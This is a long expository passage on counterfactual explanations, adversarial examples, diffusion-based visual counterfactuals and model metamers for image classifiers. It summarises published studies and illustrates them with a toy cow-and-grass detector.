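A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the other label, and minimal if it changes no more than necessary. A picture with neither cow nor grass, at (0, 0), is a valid counterfactual for the cow in the pasture, but it is far from minimal and cannot show which of the two missing features mattered. Freiesleben makes a similar point about loans. If an applicant sees a profile that would have succeeded, and it differs from their own in gender as well as in the features the model used, they may blame gender even though it had no effect.

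A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features. The point (0.66, 0.39) is the closest by straight-line distance but changes both features, while (1, 0.17) changes only the grass. Sparse counterfactuals are easier to describe and leave less doubt about what caused the new label.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, add diversity. Their program, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together by minimising

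(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The loss term pushes each example towards the desired label y only until the example is clearly across the boundary, so it doesn't encourage extreme changes. The second term keeps the examples close to x. The third rewards variety through the determinant of a matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For the cow detector's counterfactuals (1, 0.17) and (0, 0.83), it is 0.86 when distance is the sum of the absolute differences. An optional last step makes the results sparser by undoing small changes one at a time, as long as the example keeps the new label.

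A diverse set of counterfactuals partly protects against an unlucky choice of distance measure. Someone who saw only (0, 0.83) would probably think the cow detector was sound until they also saw (1, 0.17).

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all of its examples were valid, even when they requested ten at a time, whereas methods without a diversity term often produced duplicates or failures. DiCE's examples were also further from the original input, so there is a trade-off between diversity and making the smallest change. Some examples exposed questionable rules in the models. In one bail case, the model would have reached a different decision if the defendant had been Caucasian. Counterfactuals for the income model included getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more.

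To estimate how much a person could learn from a set of examples, Mothilal and colleagues trained a classifier on the original input and its counterfactuals. The classifier gives a new input the label of its nearest example. With at most ten counterfactuals, it predicted the model's labels near the original input about as well as LIME, a method that fits a simple model to 5,000 sampled points. That result is encouraging, but a person may not generalise as the classifier does. Predicting the model's labels is also easier than noticing that they are wrong, and Mothilal and colleagues say that their measures cannot replace experiments with people.

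### When the search misses the smallest change

Running the model once on a counterfactual is enough to check that it is valid, but checking that it is minimal would require ruling out every nearer input. The usual search programs take small steps that improve the objective. With a neural network, they can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small step helps although a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore try several random starting points and keep the best result.

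Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this weakness. They imagined a dishonest company that wants to favour one group while passing a fairness audit. The auditor uses a counterfactual search to compare how far people in each group are from a favourable decision. The company trains its model together with a small shift to the inputs. A search that starts from a person's real data gets stuck at a distant counterfactual for both groups, but a search that starts from the shifted data finds a much closer one. The company then applies the shift only for the group it favours.

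One of their models predicts violent crime in US communities from 99 numerical features. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the shift, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of the distance the auditor had seen. The model's accuracy was 80.9 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary model. DiCE and two other search methods were also vulnerable, but the distance fell by a smaller factor, between 2.0 and 4.5 across two datasets.

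The auditor's counterfactuals in this experiment are valid but far from minimal. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point of the search, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3 percent. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also weakened the attack. The attack assumes that the company controls training and knows the auditor's method, which could be realistic because public agencies often publish their tests.

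Even an honest model's counterfactuals may stop being valid after retraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the closest possible counterfactuals are particularly unstable because they lie near the boundary. For example, the cow detector outputs "not a cow" at (0.65, 0.38), but it would output "cow" again if retraining raised the weight on the animal from 2 to 2.2. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar accuracy differ substantially in their counterfactuals. Replacing only the last part of a model, which turns its internal features into a label, was enough to change its counterfactuals.

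Several recent methods therefore search for counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires the new label to have a minimum average probability across a group of plausible models. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a guarantee for model changes up to a given size. But *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared methods under eight kinds of model change and found that their ranking depended on the kind. A guarantee for small changes to a model's parameters was little help in predicting what would happen after retraining.

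Robustness is useful to a loan applicant who needs months to act on the advice, but it can make it harder to find a wrong concept that a model has learned. The better cow detector from the discussion of prototypes, 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, outputs "cow" for the whole cow with little grass and "not a cow" for the nearly full pasture at (0, 0.83). A method that required both detectors to agree on the new label would discard the pasture, which exposes the first detector's fault, and keep the whole cow, which hides it. We should expect models with different boundaries to have different counterfactuals.

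### When the smallest change is invisible

All the features so far have had names, but an ordinary image network receives only pixel values. The smallest change that flips its label is usually noise too faint to see.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture has 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the score is a weighted sum in which every weight has the same size, w. Changing each value by 0.004, about one step of brightness on a normal screen, can lower the score by 150,000 × 0.004 × w = 600w. This change has a straight-line length of 0.004 × √150,000 ≈ 1.5. Switching three values from black to white is a longer change (√3 ≈ 1.7), but it alters the score by at most 3w. A search for the shortest change will therefore spread it thinly over the whole picture. Real networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about how much of their vulnerability to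 such small changes this argument explains.

The strict definition of a counterfactual leads to an adversarial example, an altered input on which the model and a person disagree. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest such alteration "a counterfactual by a different name". They attribute adversarial examples to poor distance measures and to images that fall slightly outside the space of real ones.

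*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the similarity mathematically. DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, moves an input by −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖², where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score. For the cow detector, this is the step from (1, 0.9) to (0.66, 0.39). The paper proved that for a linear score, the method of Wachter and colleagues with a target of 0 and a suitable λ gives the same result as DeepFool. It also compared attacks with counterfactual methods on data about income, bail and credit. When an attack and a counterfactual method were of the same type, their rankings of features by amount of change had correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. However, all these data were in tables of named features, where even an attack's output would be fairly easy to read.

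Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and say they differ in meaning. A list of pixel values and a list of facts about a loan applicant are the same kind of mathematical object, but people can put only changes to the facts into words.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. For example, the nearest image to a 3 that a perfect digit classifier labels "9" is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because it really shows a 9. Freiesleben adds that a smaller difference is how close the input must be. A counterfactual must be the closest input with another label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the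 attacker's purpose. The type of data does not distinguish them, since adversarial examples also exist for tables. For instance, a loan applicant might succeed by claiming to own two more pets.

The perfect classifier is a convincing reason to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. This is consistent with the work of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who compared algorithms, because the same algorithm can return a correctly labelled input for one model and a mislabelled one for another. Freiesleben's distinction is also more useful for finding out that a model has learned the wrong concept, because the mislabelled examples expose the fault. The whole cow with little grass counts as an adversarial example if we allow a large enough distance, since the detector rejects it and a person would not. The nearly full pasture at (0, 0.83) is only a counterfactual, because a person would agree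 with its new label. The drawback is that someone must know the true label, and Freiesleben concedes that the definition offers no way to recognise a mislabelled input without it.

Faint noise also produces mislabelled inputs, but it does little to help diagnose a particular fault. Ordinary image networks are vulnerable to it whether or not they rely on grass, and a viewer sees two apparently identical pictures of a cow with different labels. However, Freiesleben is sympathetic to the view that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label in the training data but that people do not use. If that view is right, the noise could be a correct explanation of the model's concept, but people would be unable to interpret it.

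A better measure of distance might not solve this. Freiesleben points out that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matched human judgement would also be small between them. The alternative is to restrict which images the search may return. Wachter and colleagues say it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original. Many later methods therefore search only among the realistic images that a generator can produce.

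## Generating realistic counterfactuals, and whose concept they show

A generator is a model that has learned to produce images resembling those in a collection. Restricting a counterfactual search to images that a generator can produce rules out most patterns of faint noise, so the change that flips the label is more likely to be visible. But the generator's own associations, such as cows with grass, also affect the image, as they can when DEXTER uses Stable Diffusion. To learn the classifier's concept from a counterfactual, a viewer needs to know whether a change came from the classifier or the generator.

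### Running the classifier backwards

One family of methods avoids the second model by using a classifier that is itself invertible. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, built such a network for a user study. The network φ converts an image x into a list of features z = φ(x) without losing any information, so an exact inverse φ⁻¹ converts any such list back into an image. A linear layer then computes the score wᵀz + b. To make a counterfactual, the program moves the features along the weight vector w and inverts the result:

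x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The score changes by exactly α·wᵀw, so the program can calculate the step it needs. If the features were the animal and the grass of the cow detector, then w = (2, 3) and wᵀw = 13. A step of α = −0.17 would lower the score of the cow in the pasture from 2.2 to 0 and move the input to (0.66, 0.39), the same point that the straight-line search found. In a real invertible network the features have no names, and people have to work out from the image what the step changed.

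The method is fast. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis, 2021) generates a counterfactual in the time it takes to evaluate the network twice, while some competing methods need a thousand evaluations or more. The method is also faithful to the classifier in one important respect, because the function that generates the image is the exact inverse of the function that classifies it. However, it works only for classifiers that are invertible from the start, and most are not. The exact inverse also does not guarantee that the new image will look realistic. Sixt and colleagues trained their network both to predict labels and to model the images themselves, and the realism depends on how well the network learned to model the images.

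### Searching the controls of a generator

For an ordinary classifier, a developer can train a separate generator and search its controls. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, used StyleGAN2, a generator that learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. StyleGAN2 has many internal "style coordinates", and changing one of them often changes a single visible attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. Their method, StylEx, has three steps:

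1. An encoder and the generator learn to reconstruct real images. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and the training objective penalises reconstructions that the classifier scores differently from the originals.
2. A search program changes each style coordinate up and down in many images and runs the classifier every time. It selects the coordinate that raises the target class most on average, sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.
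3. For a particular image, the program shows the attributes that affect its score most, or combines attributes until the label flips.

The first step matters because a generator trained without the classifier may be unable to produce the features the classifier responds to. Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's label. They tested one classifier that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The rate was 0 percent with a generator trained without the classifier, which had produced only healthy eyes, and 100 percent with StylEx. For diseased leaves, the rate rose from 58 to 91 percent. For the perceived age of faces, it barely changed (93 and 94 percent), presumably because any good generator of faces can produce the relevant features.

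### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods use diffusion models. During training, random noise is added to images in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse them. It can then turn pure noise into a new image. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first paper to use this process for counterfactuals. Its method, DiME, adds only part of the noise to the original image, which preserves the rough layout, and steers the denoising towards another label.

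Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a similar procedure. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The program shifts the mean to

μ + Σ∇[C₁ log p(y | x̂) − C₂ d(x, x̂)].

Here x̂ is an estimate of the finished image, p(y | x̂) is the classifier's probability for the target class y, and d(x, x̂) is the estimate's distance from the original image x. The constants C₁ and C₂ balance the two aims, much as λ does in Wachter and colleagues' search. Augustin and colleagues also rescale the two gradients so that the same constants work for different images and classifiers.

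The program uses the estimate x̂ because ordinary classifiers have not learned to handle noisy images. In a small test on photographs of faces, DiME flipped 97.9 percent of the labels, but only 19.7 percent when the classifier received the noisy images directly. When Jeanneret and colleagues added and removed noise with no guidance from the classifier, 8.6 percent of the labels still flipped, because the diffusion model had changed something that affected the classifier's output.

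DiME is slow because it runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times for each explanation. A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in a single step. *FiRe* (2026) reports that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable, and proposes refining the image under fixed noise instead. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine the edit to part of the image. Other methods replace diffusion with flow matching, in which a network learns a direction of movement at every point between two sets of images. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching to move an image directly towards a target class, with less computation.

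This last change affects fidelity as well as speed. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all information about the class would come from the classifier under study. A model trained with class labels could produce a convincing example of the target class with little guidance from the classifier. *LeapFactual* (2025) reduces this risk by training its flow on the labels the classifier predicts.

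### The generator dilemma

If the generator constrains the search only weakly, the result can still be noise. When an accurate ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model of Augustin and colleagues, the classifier labelled a picture of a ladybird "weevil" with a confidence of 0.99, although hardly anything in the picture had changed. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how common this is by giving the finished images to other classifiers. When ConvNeXt, another accurate classifier, was the only guide, it assigned the target class to about 83 percent of the images, while four other classifiers did so for between 1 and 20 percent.

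A strong generator causes the opposite problem. Suppose it has learned from the cow detector's training photographs and produces only pictures in which animal and grass vary together as they do in those photographs, along the line from (0, 0.1) to (1, 0.9). On this line, the detector's score is 4.4a − 2.2, so its label flips at (0.5, 0.5). The better detector, 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, has a score of 4.98a − 2.49 on the same line and flips at the same point. Both detectors would therefore get the same counterfactual, in which half the cow and nearly half the grass disappear. This picture hides the first detector's fault, because it lies exactly on the intended boundary, and it wrongly suggests that the better detector relies on grass, which it barely does.

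The generator in this example is perfectly realistic, so it produces only pictures like those in training and cannot reach the disagreement region, which contains no training pictures. Väth and colleagues note that both diffusion methods assume a diffusion model trained on the same images as the classifier. Training the generator without class labels does not solve this problem, because unlabelled photographs of cows in pastures still show cows on grass. A generator trained on a broader collection, including cows on beaches, would be better.

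According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), image editors that follow text instructions infer what belongs together from correlations in their training data, so even minor edits can cause spurious changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions or a quirk of the optimisation. It proposes a method that doesn't use a generator.

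Some methods deliberately avoid changing spurious features, which can hide a classifier's reliance on them. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) penalises such changes. It acknowledges that the classifier may rely on these features, but argues that changing them often gives no meaningful or actionable explanation. This approach may suit someone who wants advice, but not someone looking for faults. For the cow in the pasture, where changing the animal alone cannot flip the label, the method would have to fail or change the pasture despite the penalty. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows a counterfactual for a smile classifier in which the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque. The study labels this counterfactual "false" because the smile did not change, but it is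 the one that would alert a developer to the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

The usual measures of quality can also favour counterfactuals that hide the spurious correlations a classifier uses. Researchers often count how many attributes of a face change along with the target attribute, such as smiling, and treat a low count as good. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a method would then score worse for exposing every spurious correlation than for editing only the mouth. Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares how attributes change together in the counterfactuals with how they correlate in the dataset's labels. This removes the penalty for exposing correlations, but a generator that reproduced the dataset's correlations would score well even if the classifier used none of them.

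### Guides, single edits and re-testing

Augustin and colleagues deal with the noise by adding an adversarially robust classifier, one trained to keep its answers when someone adds faint noise to its inputs. Its gradients point towards changes that people can see. The program uses the robust gradient unchanged if it is within 30 degrees of the original classifier's gradient. Otherwise it uses the nearest direction within that limit. That direction has a component of cos 30° = 0.87 along the original classifier's gradient, so a small step still raises that classifier's score for the target class.

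The guide works, but it adds a third model's concept to the images. With the guide, the four other classifiers assigned the target class to 28 to 54 percent of the images generated for ConvNeXt, up from 1 to 20 percent. Väth and colleagues then tried to explain an untrained network with random weights, which has learned no concept. Five trained classifiers still recognised the target class in 14 to 23 percent of the resulting images. Without the guide, they recognised it in only 0 to 4 percent, so nearly all of this meaningful content came from the robust classifier.

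Väth and colleagues recommend rejecting any image that is not a valid counterfactual for the classifier under study. This would have removed every image made for the random network, because that network never gave the target label. The check is a sensible minimum, but an image can pass it even if the visible changes come from the guide and the new label comes from faint noise. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a robust guide by choosing the region to edit with a heat map. This removes one possible source of foreign content, but the generator is still another.

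A stronger check is to divide the change into parts and test each part alone. For the realistic counterfactual of the cow in the pasture, this immediately distinguishes the two detectors:

| Picture | a | g | Score of the grass-reliant detector | Score of the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in the pasture | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.49 |
| Realistic counterfactual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the grass changed | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.45 |
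| Only the animal changed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

The change in the grass lowers the first detector's score by 1.2 and the second's by only 0.04. StylEx runs this kind of test whenever it changes one coordinate and reruns the classifier. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let users switch individual concepts on and off while a diffusion model generates the image. Their method also preserves correlations between features, which helps make the images realistic but could bring back the problem that single edits are supposed to solve.

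Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, create counterfactuals without generating images. Their program, DeX, explains why a classifier considers a photograph private. It describes the photograph in words, subtracts up to three of the named concepts from the image's embedding (the list of numbers that the classifier receives), and checks whether the label changes. This avoids the visual flaws and inherited biases of image generators. But subtracting "baby" also made the embedding less similar to "one year old", so an edit can still affect related concepts. DeX also tests only concepts that the description mentions, so it would miss a watermark that the description left out.

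### Signals that people do not see

An experiment on training data suggests that a plausible counterfactual may still work through something invisible. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, generated counterfactuals by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + γ·loss(x′, y′) − τ·q(x′, y′) + β·(number of values changed).

The first and last terms keep the change small and sparse, and the loss pushes the image towards the target label y′. The function q makes the counterfactual "plausible" by estimating how typical x′ is of real images in the target class.

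They applied this to WaterBirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird. For each photograph, they chose a target label at random, altered the image to suit that label, and gave the altered image that label. The alterations were so faint that the paper shows them magnified 40 times. To a person, the new collection would look like the old one with many wrong labels. Yet a network trained only on this collection correctly classified 86.5 percent of unaltered test photographs, compared with 87.6 percent for a network trained on the original photographs and labels.

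The target labels were random, so the visible bird could not help the new network predict them. The network must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs. The alterations therefore contained patterns that real members of the target class share. These patterns were part of the first classifier's concept, even though people could not see them. This fits the view, which Freiesleben favours for adversarial examples, that classifiers use predictive patterns that people do not.

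Suppose a generated counterfactual visibly changes the bird's beak and also adds a faint pattern of this kind. The viewer will naturally attribute the new label to the beak, although the pattern alone may have been enough. Editing only the beak in the original photograph and running the classifier again would show whether the beak change is enough to produce the new label.

The new network also did better on the rarest group, water birds on land, which had only 56 training photographs. Accuracy on the worst group was 76 percent, compared with 65 percent after ordinary training and between 57 and 63 percent after training on three kinds of less plausible alteration. Sadiku and colleagues conclude that plausible counterfactuals make a network rely more on the bird and less on the background. But the comparison does not isolate plausibility, because their counterfactuals were also sparser than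 the alternatives. The networks had also been pre-trained on other images, so the alterations may only have had to activate features the networks had already learned. Sadiku and colleagues leave more powerful estimates of plausibility to future work. It is not yet known whether counterfactuals from diffusion models carry similar hidden patterns.

### Realistic images of the retina

Medical images are a demanding test of realism because experts know what real ones look like. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful ...*, used the diffusion method with a robust guide on photographs of the retina. Their classifier detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye's blood vessels. The method added small lesions to healthy retinas and removed them from diseased ones.

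Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the one generated image in sets of three. They succeeded 36.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. When the images came from an older method that uses no diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4 percent of the time. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated images showed the disease. They agreed with the dataset's label for 81 percent of the real images and with the intended target for 78 percent of the generated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the researchers had selected generated images that more than five people had taken for real.

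These tests suit the uses that Ilanchezian and colleagues mainly have in mind, such as training doctors and educating patients, but they give little evidence that the counterfactuals are faithful to the classifier. A generator trained on labelled photographs to draw diseased retinas could pass both tests without using a classifier. If the classifier had a serious fault, faithful counterfactuals could even do worse on the second test. For example, if the classifier relied on a device logo in the corner of the image, a faithful counterfactual would change the logo and leave the retina alone, and ophthalmologists would disagree with the target label.

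The study's results show how hard it is to tell whether a change in a picture comes from the classifier or the diffusion model. When the ordinary classifier guided the process without the robust one, it added hardly any visible lesions to healthy retinas, but the diffusion model still removed lesions from diseased ones. The removal may therefore come more from the diffusion model than from the classifier. The program also never drew some signs of advanced disease, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may not have used these signs, but the signs were also rare in the training images, so the diffusion model may have been unable to draw them.

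The same question arises with the cross-sectional scans of the retina, where ophthalmologists identified the generated images more often than chance. When the program turned a severely diseased scan into a healthy one, it filled the cavities with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. The classifier may have learned to use texture and ignore thickness, which would be a fault, or the generator may have failed to redraw the whole structure. Changing only the thickness in a real scan and running the classifier on the result would help distinguish these explanations.

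## Different inputs that the model treats as the same

A counterfactual shows a change that alters a model's output, but we can also search for changes that don't affect the output. If a cow detector gives the same score to pictures of a cow and an empty field, a viewer who compares them might infer that the detector is responding to something other than the animal.

The approach comes from research on human vision, where metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical. Researchers learned from such matches that people see colour through three types of sensor. Similarly, finding which inputs a neural network treats as the same shows what information it discards.

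### Same label, same score or same activations

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define three grades of equivalence, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. Two inputs get the same label.
2. They get the same score, or the same list of scores if there are many classes. All the inputs with a given score form a level set.
3. They produce the same activations at a chosen layer of the network. Inputs that come very close to this are model metamers.

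In an ordinary network, each layer receives only the output of earlier layers. Identical activations therefore lead to identical scores, and identical scores to the same label. The cow detector, s = 2a + 3g − 2.5, illustrates the first two grades:

| Picture | a | g | Score | Model's label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | cow | cow |
| Cow on a little grass | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | cow | cow |
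| Empty pasture | 0 | 0.87 | 0.1 | cow | not a cow |

All three pictures get the same label, and the last two also get the same score. Those two produce different activations if the detector keeps separate numbers for the animal and the grass until the final step. If it adds those numbers together in an early layer, no later layer can distinguish the cow from the empty pasture. Metamers can therefore help locate the point in a network where a distinction disappears.

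If a model shared our concept, inputs it treats as equivalent should look to us like the same kind of thing. When a model gives the same label to two inputs that a person labels differently, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. The same is true of inputs with equal scores or activations, because they also get the same label. We already know that image classifiers make mistakes, so a pair of equivalent inputs is useful as an explanation only if it also indicates what kind of mistake the model makes.

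The pair in the table does this well. The level set for a score of 0.1 is a straight line on which 0.2 more grass makes up for 0.3 less animal. For the better detector, 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, the line for the same score is almost vertical, so every picture on it shows about half an animal (a between 0.51 and 0.53), with any amount of grass. A viewer who saw a few pictures from each line could tell which detector relies on grass.

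But not every level set exposes the fault. The cow in the pasture has a score of 2.2, and every other picture on its line has an a of at least 0.85, so they all show nearly complete cows. All of this detector's level sets with scores above 1.5 contain only cows.

### Building metamers and showing them to people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, turned this reasoning into an experiment. Their program first records the activations A that a natural image produces at a chosen layer. It then starts from an image of random noise, which produces activations A′, and changes the pixels step by step to reduce

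‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The network stays fixed. After 24,000 steps, the program keeps the metamer only if its activations match the original's much better than those of randomly paired training images match each other, and the network gives it the same label as the original.

Feather and colleagues started the search from noise because noise doesn't favour any kind of object. A search that started from the original photograph would immediately return that photograph.

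One experiment used metamers of 400 photographs, made from several layers of ten image networks, five of them trained on the standard ImageNet collection and five on larger ones. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck. In a parallel experiment with two speech-recognition networks, participants heard a two-second clip and identified the word in the middle from 793 possibilities.

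These tasks don't require a metamer to look or sound identical to the original. A person can tell two pictures of a bear apart by details that have nothing to do with bears, but a network that has learned only to recognise objects can reasonably ignore those details, so a fairer test is whether the metamer still looks like a bear.

For most networks, metamers from the early layers closely resembled the originals. People's recognition of the metamers then fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones (chance was about 6 percent for pictures and 0.1 percent for words). The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the originals. Many late-layer metamers looked or sounded like noise to people, and participants' wrong answers had no reliable pattern.

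Feather and colleagues tested two possible causes of poor late-layer metamers. The first was training on human labels, but networks that learned from unlabelled images had equally poor late-layer metamers. The second was the tendency of image networks to rely on texture more than shape, but training on images with altered textures, which reduces this tendency, made no difference.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes a network robust to faint, deliberately misleading noise, made the metamers of every image network they tried it on more recognisable. Training with random noise of the same size did not help. Even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. The researchers add that having only 16 categories inflates the scores, because people can often choose correctly even when an image is badly distorted.

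In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) found a similar benefit with a stricter test. They asked 12 people to tell images apart while looking at a fixed point. Images that matched the originals in an ordinary network's representation were almost always easy to distinguish from them. Images that matched in an adversarially trained network's representation became harder to distinguish the further they were from the centre of gaze, until performance was near chance. The adversarially trained network may therefore discard some of the same information as human peripheral vision.

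It isn't clear why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to misleading noise and how recognisable the networks' metamers were (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant. The one designed to avoid distortions from coarse sampling had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the brain's visual cortex.

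### Most metamers are particular to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, people tended to recognise the same metamers other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks comes largely from invariances (changes a network ignores) that are specific to each network.

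This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of one network can disagree widely on unusual images, but it also makes metamers less useful for finding spurious features. The link between cows and grass is in the training data, so many networks trained on those data should learn it. If one network classifies a noise-like image as a cow and the others don't clearly assign it to any class, the cause is probably a quirk of that network rather than a shared reliance on grass.

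People might have individual quirks of this kind too. Nobody can check this by the same method, because generating a metamer requires access to a system's internal workings. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to a network's training and design considerably reduced its quirks, so a recognition system need not have so many.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the quirks of individual networks by matching several networks at once. Their program takes ten steps with one network, then ten with the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. The search then can't rely on an invariance that only one network has, because changes that exploit it would alter the other networks' responses.

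The method worked well even in late layers for groups of convolutional networks, the older and more common design for images. Other networks recognised about 42 percent of the late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20 percent in most previous experiments. The method worked less well for vision transformers, a newer design. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. All these results come from other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so we don't know how well people would recognise the metamers.

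An ensemble metamer also explains a group of networks rather than any single one. This may help when looking for a fault that they all learned from the same data, but it is a disadvantage for a developer examining one model, because the search is designed to avoid whatever distinguishes that model from the others.

### Metamers of graphs and of people

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They kept the links and searched for new node features that would produce the same first-layer activations. With one common design and a collection of papers called Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction), yet the network gave 96 percent of the nodes the same label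 as before. Across six designs and five datasets, 82 to 99.9 percent of labels stayed the same.

They explain how much freedom such a search has. If an input has d features, and the activations respond to small changes in r independent directions, then there are

d − r

independent directions in which the input can change slightly without affecting the activations. The cow detector has two features and one score, so there is one such direction, the line on which grass replaces animal. Wider layers, which can respond to more directions, reduced the excessive invariance. So did adversarial training.

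When Xu and colleagues instead varied the links between nodes in two of the designs, the search recovered a graph almost identical to the original, yet still matched only about 80 percent of the labels. They conclude that these networks have no structural metamers. The study had no human participants, and each node's features are a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A low cosine similarity shows that the lists differ, but not that a person would put the nodes in different categories.

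In *MAME*, Kamao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction and looked for the metamers of people. Their program changes a photograph along directions taken from a layer of an adversarially trained network. The participant then tries to distinguish the result from the original in a brief presentation away from the centre of gaze. The program makes the change smaller after two correct answers and larger after a mistake, until it finds the size at which people begin to notice it. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) counts a generated scene as a metamer if a viewer mistakes it for one they saw earlier.

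The eight participants in the study by Kamao and colleagues missed larger changes when the changes came from the network's first layer than from later layers. Kamao and colleagues infer that early layers match human vision less well. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which early-layer metamers were the most recognisable, because the two methods measure different things. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but that leave a network's response the same, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that alter the response but that people miss. An early layer can discard very little and still respond to details that people don't see.

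### Changing the content and keeping the scores

Jacobsen and colleagues found equivalent images without a search. They built an invertible network, as Sixt and colleagues later did for counterfactuals. The first part of the list of numbers that it computes for an image, zₛ, holds the scores for 1,000 classes. The rest, zₙ, has no effect on the classification. The program takes the scores from one image and the remaining numbers from another, and runs the network backwards:

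x* = F⁻¹(zₛ from image 1, zₙ from image 2).

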